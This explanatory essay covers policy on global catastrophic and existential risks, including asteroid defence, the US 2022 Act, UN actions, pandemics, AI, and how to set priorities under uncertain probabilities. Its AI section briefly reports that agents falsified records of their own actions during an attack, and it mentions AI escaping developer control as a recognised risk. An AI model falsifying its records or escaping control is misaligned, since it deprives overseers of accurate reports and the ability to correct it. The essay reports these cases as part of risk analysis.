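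The search for the largest asteroids lowered the estimated risk a great deal. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of a collision with an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across at 1 in 6,000 in an average century. But astronomers had already found about 95% of these asteroids, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Only the missing 5% still counted:

1/6,000 × 5% = 1 in 120,000

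The risk fell because people knew more about the asteroids, not because any asteroid had moved. If one had been on a collision course, people would probably have had decades to respond.

NASA also tested deflection in September 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 m across that circles a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by about 33 minutes. One success with a small asteroid doesn't guarantee that the method would work on a large one, and Willis and colleagues still call deflection experimental. NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) have also run five exercises based on imaginary impacts, according to Sundaram and Mani. After recommendations at the United Nations in 2013, space agencies and observatories set up an international network to share warnings and a group to plan missions.

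The warning network's first real case was 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 50 m across discovered in December 2024. The chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 soon passed 1%, and the network issued its first threat communication, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. More observations raised the chance to 3.1%, as The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4* reports. Within days it had dropped to 1 in 20,000, according to EarthSky, and astronomers later ruled out a collision.

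They hadn't made a mistake when the figure was rising. At first, astronomers knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere along a very long line when it crossed the Earth's path. With invented figures, and treating every point on the line as equally likely:

- Line 1,000,000 km long, with the Earth (12,700 km across) on it: 1.3%
- Line 400,000 km long, with the Earth still on it: 3.2%
- Line 200,000 km long, with the Earth no longer on it: 0%

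Better measurements shorten the line of the asteroid's possible positions, so the calculated probability of impact usually rises until the Earth is no longer on that line. Even at 3.1%, the odds were about 31 to 1 that further observations would rule out an impact.

Astronomers gave asteroid 2024 YR4 a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when they observed it again with the James Webb Space Telescope. They cut the uncertainty in its position from 700 to 50 milliarcseconds and calculated that it would pass about 22,900 km from the Moon, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026). They also ruled out a collision with Earth for the next 100 years.

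No other major risk offers all these advantages. Volcanologists have a fair idea of how often huge eruptions happen, but no credible way to prevent one. Epidemiologists can't draw up a near-complete list of the viruses that might cause a pandemic and predict the course of each. A few more weeks of observation will not reveal whether there will be a nuclear war in 2032, because that depends on decisions leaders have not yet made. Unlike asteroids, terrorists and hostile governments might adapt to the defences against them.

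### The American Act and the RAND assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the United States passed in December 2022, is probably the most direct official use of the field's ideas. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to obtain expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. They must also plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, test the plan in an exercise and report to Congress. The planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state governments may barely function and that the armed forces are too busy to help much.

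Congress avoided the argument about humanity's "potential" by defining existential risk in the U.S. Code only as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship would not qualify. The Act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security no new authority except to coordinate the work, and its sections on the plan and the exercise do not specify a budget.

RAND carried out the assessment. Willis and colleagues searched research databases for unclassified work on six hazards and summarised it. Besides deaths, they considered damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of basic human capabilities. They chose not to focus on probabilities because the evidence for some hazards was too thin for them to trust any estimate, including one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought that single numbers would hide important differences between the hazards.

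| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | About once every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, much weaker on when, where and with what global effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, less certain on indirect ones |
| Climate change | 2 °C of warming is likely, and the chance of more than 4 °C is below 1% | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
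| Pandemics | Natural ones are becoming more likely | Little on laboratory accidents or engineered diseases |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. They gave no figure for the total risk in their key findings, although Congress had asked for one. This was defensible given how much experts disagree, but it left Congress unable to compare the total with other threats.

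The field clearly influenced the assessment. Willis and colleagues discuss Bostrom's and Ord's definitions at length, and they thank RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. But they did not simply copy the field's ranking. Their summary of the worst consequences mentions human extinction for asteroids and nuclear war but not for pandemics, whereas Ord ranked engineered pandemics as the second most dangerous risk he named.

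Their recommendations are general: more research, more international dialogue, and plans for risks backed by adequate evidence. No agency has to carry them out.

Four years after the Act, neither the plan nor a report on the exercise appears to be public. Meanwhile, the future of FEMA, which must lead much of this work, has been in doubt. President Trump called for the agency to be dissolved in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). In May 2026, his review council suggested that states should take on more of the work, according to another Congressional Research Service publication. In September, Grawert and Abazajian (2026) argued in *Administration’s Arbitrary, Unlawful Cuts to FEMA Funding and Staff Threaten American Communities* that cancelled grants and staff cuts had limited FEMA's ability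 to respond to disasters.

There is a reasonable case for letting states handle ordinary floods and storms, but it makes little sense for the disasters in the Act, because Congress told the planners to prepare for the possibility that the states had stopped functioning.

### Mentions and decisions at the United Nations

The UN's disaster risk office has worked with the International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies around the world, to bring extreme risks into its planning. This work led to a 2023 briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential, and to Sundaram and Mani's review.

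The practical results are patchy. The UN publishes standard descriptions of hazards for governments to use. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, found that the 2025 edition covers asteroids and large eruptions but omits food system failures and nuclear war, although it lists armed conflict. The omission of nuclear war is especially odd because most of the UN's mentions of existential risk concern it (Boyd and Wilson, 2020). Apparently disaster planners don't see it as part of their job.

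In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Pact for the Future, in which they acknowledged "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The pact isn't legally binding, and Boyd and Wilson point out that it lacks developed mechanisms for carrying out its promises.

Two later decisions went somewhat further than a sentence in a declaration by creating bodies to study the risks. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which an annex to the pact had promised. Neither panel can limit anybody's weapons or computers, and the last treaty that capped the American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

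### What national risk registers leave out

Many governments list the main dangers to their country in a national risk register. In 2023, Boyd and Wilson examined five of the assessments behind these registers and found few or no global catastrophic risks in them. Kevin Kohler studied nine and reached a similar conclusion. Norwegian officials wrote in a single sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not discuss how that would affect the rest of the world.

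Rare disasters often miss the list because officials look only a few years ahead. But Boyd and Wilson calculate that several existential risks each have a higher expected death toll than all the usual natural hazards combined, even if one counts only people now alive and looks only one year ahead. Their calculation depends on the same disputed probabilities as every other estimate in the field, but it is still a good argument for listing these risks, because officials can hardly weigh a danger they have left out.

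Uncertainty is a poor reason to leave these risks out, because registers already contain very uncertain figures. In 2015, Swiss officials put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80, and in 2020 they put it at 1 in 1,700. Boyd and Wilson also used six imaginary risks to test how much a ranking depends on the assessors' assumptions. They varied the time horizon, how heavily they discounted future harm, and whether they considered a challenging scenario or the worst case. The order of the risks changed in seven of eight analyses. The public might disagree with such choices, but officials rarely explain them.

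Britain publishes a detailed risk register, and in 2025 it added a resilience plan and an analysis of slow-moving "chronic" risks. New Zealand's government issued a draft briefing on long-term hazards in August 2025 that left out war. Boyd and Wilson, who work in New Zealand, think a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere could cut off the country's fuel imports and leave farmers unable to run their machinery. They cite the United States as a model because of the 2022 Act and the RAND assessment, which seems generous because the Act has had few visible results.

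Even a high ranking on a risk register does not oblige anyone to prepare, and many local officials don't know the registers exist. In 2020, governments learned that a risk could rank near the top and still get little preparation.

### Who warned about pandemics, and who listened?

Britain put pandemic influenza at the top of its first public risk register in 2008, and New Zealand's government rated a pandemic as both fairly likely and catastrophic in 2011. Existential risk researchers' warnings that a pandemic might come were therefore not new to governments. The researchers put more emphasis on the worst cases, especially engineered diseases.

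Some of the best-known warnings before COVID-19 came from work that the field's donors paid for. With money from Open Philanthropy, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran exercises in which former officials and executives responded to imaginary pandemics. In one, in October 2019, a new coronavirus spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million in 18 months. The organisers called for governments and companies to plan together for medical supplies, keep travel and trade going, and fight misinformation. The first cases in Wuhan came to light about ten weeks later, too soon for anyone to have done much with this advice. But the centre had run a similar exercise in Washington in 2018, and the American government was still badly short of masks and tests in early 2020.

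Other work from the same circle now looks less sound. Also in October 2019, the centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative published an index of how prepared 195 countries were, again partly with Open Philanthropy's money. They were right that no country was fully prepared. But they ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both later had far more Covid deaths per person than New Zealand, which came 35th. The index measured things like laboratories and written plans, and showed little about whether leaders would use them well.

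Kohler also found that COVID-19 exceeded the most severe pandemic scenario in most of the national assessments he studied, although it killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic because it had planned for influenza. These findings support the field's general advice to consider cases worse than the familiar ones.

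Martin Rees made a more specific prediction, betting that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties by the end of 2020. He was right if COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, but nobody has established whether it did.

Much of the most useful preparation came from people outside the field. Governments and health charities launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations in 2017, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The coalition funded work at Oxford on a vaccine against MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and scientists there later used the same technology against COVID-19.

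Governments have done more since the pandemic, but with little enforcement. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement after more than three years of talks. They left the hardest part, how to share dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines, to a later annex. The United States, which has left the WHO, is not part of the agreement. The existing health regulations were legally binding in 2020, but Sundaram and Mani cite research showing that many countries applied them only in part or deliberately ignored them. The treaty that bans biological weapons still has no system for checking whether countries comply, and its budget is small.

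### The warning about nanotechnology

Participants in the 2008 survey at Oxford gave median estimates of a 5% chance each that superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, neither of which existed at the time, would cause human extinction by 2100.

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If such machines escaped and kept copying themselves, they might consume all plant and animal life, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". In 2004 Drexler and a colleague argued that manufacturing would not require free-roaming, self-copying machines, and that deliberate weapons were the greater worry. Bostrom had taken the same view in 2002, when he ranked the misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely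 route to extinction.

Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind. Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology is materials and particles, such as the fatty droplets that carry the active ingredient in some COVID-19 vaccines. The survey's estimate runs to 2100, so it could still prove reasonable. But a government that had followed the 2002 ranking and put nanotechnology first would have spent more than 20 years preparing for weapons that nobody knows how to make.

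Another false alarm came in 1991, when Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to cool much of Asia and damage its harvests. The smoke stayed too low to do that, and its effects were mostly regional. Sagan had been too confident about where the smoke would go, but this doesn't refute nuclear winter, because smoke from burning cities might behave differently.

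### The warning about AI

AI has gone very differently. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, most AI researchers considered the subject remote. By 2026, AI systems could solve research-level mathematics problems and work for long periods as agents. Some had begun to behave in ways the field had warned about. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents worked out how to falsify records of their own actions. Bostrom had described in 2014 how an AI system might hide its behaviour from the people overseeing it.

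The field was less successful at predicting how AI would develop. Bostrom wrote at length about copying a human brain in software but hardly discussed systems that learn from huge amounts of human writing, which is how companies built today's most capable models. A government that used his book as a technical guide would have watched the wrong laboratories, though it would have done well to treat the book as a reason to hire AI specialists early.

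Governments have gone further on AI than on most of the field's other subjects. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. Its officials gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026. A California law in force since January 2026 makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents.

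People in the field helped bring this about. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored an earlier, stricter California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The law that replaced it counts a model escaping its developer's control among the catastrophic risks. But it sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The death of a tenth of humanity would be millions of times larger. Legislators could vote for the law without believing that extinction was a real risk, and many had more ordinary dangers in mind, such as cyberattacks.

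Events since 2014 are good evidence that AI was worth studying early. They reveal much less about the chance that it will kill everyone. Suppose someone in 2014 thought there was a 50% chance that AI would stay weak for decades, a 45% chance that it would become powerful without causing extinction, and a 5% chance that it would become powerful and cause extinction. Ruling out weak AI leaves:

- Powerful, no extinction: 45 ÷ 50 = 90%
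- Powerful, extinction: 5 ÷ 50 = 10%

This person should double their estimate of the risk. Someone who had started with 49.9% and 0.1% for the same two outcomes should also double theirs, but only from 0.1% to 0.2%. They would still disagree by a factor of 50. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could narrow the gap if they were much more likely in a world heading for extinction than in one where people learn to control AI systems. The incidents so far seem fairly likely in both.

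## How should priorities be set when the estimates are this uncertain?

RAND gave Congress no overall figure for global catastrophic risk, but Congress still has to set budgets, and donors are in the same position. How much the missing numbers matter depends on whether they are deciding to spend anything at all, dividing money between risks, or choosing projects.

### Is it worth spending anything?

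Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if it counts only the benefits to people alive today. American agencies already assign a dollar value to the lives they expect a new rule to save, usually around $10 million per life. They estimate this value from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, for instance by buying smoke alarms, and from the higher wages people demand for dangerous jobs.

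At that price, a disaster that killed all 340 million Americans would cost:

340 million × $10 million = $3.4 quadrillion

A $1 billion programme therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by:

$1 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 3 in 10 million

If the chance of extinction were 1 in 1,000, the programme would have to remove only about 1/3,400 of that risk to meet this threshold.

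Shulman and Thornley consider a much larger package of measures, costing up to $400 billion over ten years, against disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They assume that it would lower the chance of such a disaster during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. At a cautious $7 million per life, that reduction would be worth $1.27 trillion to Americans, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years. Both figures exceed the cost, so the package passes the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the discounted benefit comes from years of life for people already born.

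It would be hard to know whether the measures had lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and say it seems plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail, so for now the figure is their judgement.

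The 2022 forecasting tournament (XPT) gives some reason for doubt. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies their method to its results. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.01%, and of losing at least a tenth of humanity at 0.85%. The chance of a disaster that killed 5 billion people would fall somewhere between the two. If it is close to the lower figure, no package could reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, because the whole risk is smaller than that. Even then, halving a 0.01% risk of extinction would be worth $170 billion to Americans at $10 million per life.

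The strongest part of the package is its spending on biological threats, which can be justified without counting the risk of extinction. This spending makes up about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. COVID-19 cost the United States some $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century. Lowering their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures would cost each year. The $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI has no comparable support from past disasters, and a package can pass the test overall even if some of its parts are useless.

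In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) applied similar reasoning to AI alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones ran a model 10 million times, with extinction risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, without counting benefits to future generations. For the United States, that would be around $2.3 trillion a year, more than 2,000 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

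But in a third of the runs, the right amount to spend was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones had no data on how well the spending would work, so he assumed a range, from no effect to one year's entire GDP eliminating 99% of the removable risk. The 8.1% depends heavily on this assumed range. Far too few people work on AI safety to use such a sum well. The case for spending more than today is much stronger than the case for any particular amount.

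### Dividing money between risks

People can disagree tenfold about the size of two risks and still agree about how to divide money between them. In the tournament, specialists gave estimates of extinction risk from both AI and nuclear weapons that were seven or eight times the superforecasters' figures. The ratio between the two risks was therefore almost the same for both groups:

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
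|---|---|---|
| AI compared with nuclear weapons | 5 times as likely | 5.5 times as likely |
| AI compared with engineered pathogens | 38 times as likely | 3 times as likely |
| Nuclear weapons compared with engineered pathogens | 7 times as likely | About half as likely |

A donor choosing only between AI and nuclear weapons could ignore the dispute over how large the risks are, which would affect only how much to spend in total. If engineered pathogens were also an option, the donor could no longer ignore the groups' disagreement, because they ranked pathogens and nuclear weapons in opposite orders.

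Even an agreed ranking of risks is not a ranking of where to give. The benefit of a grant is the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the grant removes. Suppose the specialists are right that the risks are 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear weapons, and that $100 million would remove 1/10,000 of the first or 1/1,000 of the second:

- AI: 3% × 1/10,000 = 3 in a million
- Nuclear weapons: 0.55% × 1/1,000 = 5.5 in a million

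The smaller risk is the better use of the money. These shares are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

The effect of an extra dollar is often less certain than the risk itself. A donor who estimates it faces all the uncertainty about the risk, and must also guess what the grantee will achieve and whether somebody else would have paid for the work anyway. The work can also do harm, so the donor may not even know whether the effect is good or bad. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of research on deflecting asteroids, which might also let someone steer one towards Earth. Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions for longtermists* asks whether work on AI safety might speed up AI development. Safety work has probably done so at least once, since reinforcement learning from human feedback also made AI products more useful and easier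 to sell.

Estimates of AI risk are especially hard to turn into estimates of what more money would do. An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth if nobody acts has a clear meaning. "If nobody acts" is less clear for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development, as a reader pointed out in response to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster who says 3% has presumably allowed for some of that work, and perhaps for future donations too, so we can't tell from the figure how high the risk would be without them.

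### Choosing between projects

If two programmes would each make laboratories safer, the one that prevents more accidents per dollar is probably better whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 0.01%.

Projects also affect each other's value. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first figure, and monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second:

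- Either project alone: 1% falls to 0.5%
- Both projects: 1% falls to 0.25%

If two interventions would each halve a 1 percent risk, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second removes only 0.25. Two donors who each claimed 0.5 would together claim to have eliminated the risk. Interactions between hazards complicate the estimates further, and *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most economic models still treat hazards as independent.

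### Bostrom's case for a global priority

All these sums look different to someone who counts future generations. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should be a global priority. He supposed that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. If each lived for a century:

1 billion people × 10 million centuries = 10¹⁶ lives

Lowering the chance of losing that future by one-millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average:

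10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives

Bostrom considered his estimate of the number of future lives conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. If he is right, a funder hardly needs to know how large the risk is, because almost any real reduction would be worth more than anything else the money could buy.

The calculation gives a life a million years from now the same weight as a life today. At the 7% discount rate that Shulman and Thornley used, a life saved in a century would count for less than 1/800 of one saved now, and later generations would hardly count. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* uses a rate of zero in its main model, on the grounds that people in every generation matter equally.

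Governments could hardly act on Bostrom's reasoning in full. Shulman and Thornley think it would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and that the public would vote out any government that tried this. They also think governments using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the available reduction in risk, because the best measures pass that test and each further dollar reduces risk by less.

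### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully. In *High risk, low reward* he objects that someone who believes the risk is high should also expect humanity's future to be short. In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk every century, and the expected future is worth four centuries of human life if that risk is 20% and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

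Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth and leave later risks unchanged. With a 20% risk, that raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points. Survivors would get this century and, on average, four more:

- Risk of 20% a century: 0.02 × 5 centuries = 0.1 centuries
- Risk of 2% a century: 0.002 × 50 centuries = 0.1 centuries

The results match because a higher risk leaves more risk to remove but also shortens the future by the same proportion. If *r* is the risk, *f* the fraction removed and *v* the value of a century, the benefit is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Since *f* is at most 1, the benefit can never exceed the value of a single century, which is still a great deal but far less than Bostrom's figure.

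The benefit can be far larger if the danger is temporary. The table shows what the same one-tenth cut is worth if humanity faces a 20% risk each century for a while and then only 0.01%:

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 27 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 3 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

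Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser, but he finds no account of how wisdom would reduce the risk so drastically. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from new technology, and that safety technologies can be dangerous too. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could make humanity safe.

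Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied the same reasoning to published calculations. The risk per century would have to fall to about 2 in a million for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years. That is about 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century, so the reduction Bostrom calls "tiny" may be enormous.

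Other calculations leave out background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity anyway. One well-known paper considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. Thorstad recalculated the cost of each year of life saved. Under one of the paper's three models, the results were:

- As published: $18–50
- With a total existential risk of 20% a century: $7,100–20,000
- If the spending also reduces biological risk only in this century: $35,000–100,000

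The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. But the answer depends heavily on the background risk. If that risk is 1% a century, the last range falls to $1,800–5,000.

The value of reducing existential risk also depends on how many people would otherwise be born. If birth rates stay below replacement level, that may be only about 30 billion more people, according to one projection. The reduction in risk that Bostrom considers, one-millionth of a percentage point, would then save 300 future lives rather than 100 million.

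### How strong are the replies?

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post from December 2025, argues that preventing extinction remains enormously valuable even if the chance of lasting safety is modest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can reduce extinction risk to almost nothing, and a 10% chance that it survives long enough to do so. Together, these chances reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of 100, so an initial estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives becomes 10¹⁴.

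Matthew Rendall makes a related point in *Extinction risk and longtermism*. One economist estimates extinction risk at 0.1% a year, and another thinks this is at least ten times too high. The first estimate implies an average survival time of 1,000 years, and the second at least 10,000. Someone who finds them equally credible should expect at least 5,500 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of at most about 0.018% a year. The more hopeful estimate has more influence on the average because it implies a much longer future.

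These replies are good, but they add a requirement to Bostrom's argument. His original calculation seemed to need only a large future and a small reduction in risk. As a commenter on the post observed, it now also needs a believable route to near-permanent safety. People who doubt that superintelligent AI or settling other star systems could provide that safety have much less reason to accept the argument.

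The post also says that the expected future may contain infinite value. But if every action has some tiny chance of leading to infinite value, then every action has the same infinite expected value, and a funder can't use expected value to choose between them.

Thorstad's objections hardly affect the case based on people alive now. Someone with 40 years left to live has about a 91% chance of escaping other catastrophes over that time, even if the background risk is 20% a century. A government that accepts Shulman and Thornley's reasoning can therefore ignore most of the dispute. The dispute still matters to a donor who passes over a charity that saves a life for $5,000, because that choice is usually justified by the benefits to future generations.

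### Should governments ignore the probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that three ways to justify a probability all fail here. Insurers use records of similar events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can calculate the effects of an asteroid from physics, but nobody has such a theory of AI. Forecasters can point to their past accuracy, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction.

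They also argue that records of accuracy can't be used to identify people who exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer forecasts, but nobody can run such a test on extinctions.

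Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is legitimacy. In their view, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly should be able to justify this to the people who lose by it, and a forecaster's guess is a weak justification. They would reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of nearer and more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs.

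Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that putting probabilities on such events can help policymakers. Explicit numbers let people see who has predicted AI progress well, and can be used alongside scenario planning. The first benefit does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since they already accept forecasts of AI progress.

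A reader of their essay made a better reply. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader argued, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader also asked why policies should have to work well if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

A government that refuses to use a number still makes a judgement about the risk. Suppose the US government turns down a $1 billion programme that it believes would remove a tenth of the extinction risk from AI. If it values a life at $10 million, it is acting as though that risk were below 3 in a million. It may have good reasons, but it should have to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger against bans than against research grants. A $1 billion grant would cost each American about $3, while a ban could put a company out of business because of a disputed estimate.

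### Cluelessness

A deeper problem is that people may not know whether an action helps at all. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of this problem in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. In the first, an act such as helping a stranger across the road might alter history by changing which children people conceive. But there is no reason to expect the distant effects to be good rather than bad, so it seems reasonable to ignore them.

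The harder form arises when there are specific reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Work on AI safety might prevent a disaster, or it might reassure companies and governments and so bring dangerous systems into use sooner. Suppose a programme lowers the risk by 2 in a million if it helps and raises it by 2 in a million if it backfires:

- With a 60% chance of helping, it lowers the risk by 0.4 in a million on average
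- With a 45% chance of helping, it raises the risk by 0.2 in a million on average

A funder who can't tell whether 60% or 45% is closer to the truth doesn't know whether to pay for the programme or pay to stop it. One response is to keep the whole range of probabilities and prefer an option only if it is better at every probability in that range. This avoids false precision but often leaves no preferred option.

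Cluelessness applies to global health too, so it is not a special reason to give there instead. Malaria nets save children, but they also affect population and economic growth for generations, with unknown consequences. Only someone who gives little weight to the distant future can ignore these effects, and even that person has to judge whether AI safety work will help or backfire over the next ten years.

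### Four ways to act without precise numbers

Funders can look for measures that help in many kinds of disaster. Better masks and faster detection of new diseases would be useful in an ordinary pandemic as well as an engineered one. Funders would need evidence that a measure fixes a weakness the hazards share, and this approach might do little against a hostile superintelligence. It also tends to exclude measures that would help only in the very worst cases, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would have the government spend as much on those measures as citizens are willing to give out of generosity. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

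Another method is to spread money across worldviews. Suppose a donor thinks AI and nuclear war are equally likely to be the main danger. The invented figures below show how many thousands of lives a fixed budget would save on average. In the last row, spending half the budget on either cause does three-quarters as much good as spending all of it on that cause.

| Use of the budget | If AI is the main danger | If nuclear war is | Average |
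|---|---|---|---|
| All on AI safety | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| All on food reserves | 5 | 60 | 32.5 |
| Half on each, with constant returns | 52.5 | 30 | 41 |
| Half on each, with diminishing returns | 79 | 45 | 62 |

Splitting the budget always protects the donor from achieving nothing, but it gives the best average result only if returns diminish quickly enough. The method fails if the donor has no sensible way to set the shares. If the donor compares all worldviews on one scale, a worldview that puts 10¹⁶ lives at stake will receive nearly the whole budget. Fixed shares prevent that, but someone then has to decide which worldviews deserve a share and how large each should be.

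Paying for information first makes sense when the answer could change the decision and will arrive in time. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 20% chance of working and would be worth $10 billion if it did. Funding it now yields an average net gain of $1 billion. If a study could show for certain whether the programme would work, the funder could pay for it only in that case, raising the average gain to $1.8 billion. The study would therefore be worth up to $800 million. But if the delay had more than a 44% chance of making the programme useless, funding it immediately would be better. Searching for asteroids met both conditions. AI is a harder case, because the best questions forecasters could find would, on average, have removed only about 1 point of a 25-point disagreement.

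Precaution means avoiding an action that might cause irreversible disaster, even when nobody can say how likely that is. Cremer and Kemp favour a risk-averse approach of this kind, under democratic control. It needs a plausible account of the danger and an enforceable restriction whose drawbacks are small compared with the possible harm. Without a plausible account of the danger, precaution would forbid almost anything, since people can imagine a catastrophe from most new technologies. Strict precaution would probably have prevented the Large Hadron Collider from being switched on.

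It also gives no clear answer when both choices could end in disaster. Halting AI development might prevent a catastrophe, or it might delay tools that would stop a pandemic. A temporary halt is easier to defend than a permanent one because it does less harm if the fear proves groundless, but it achieves little unless people use the time to learn or prepare.
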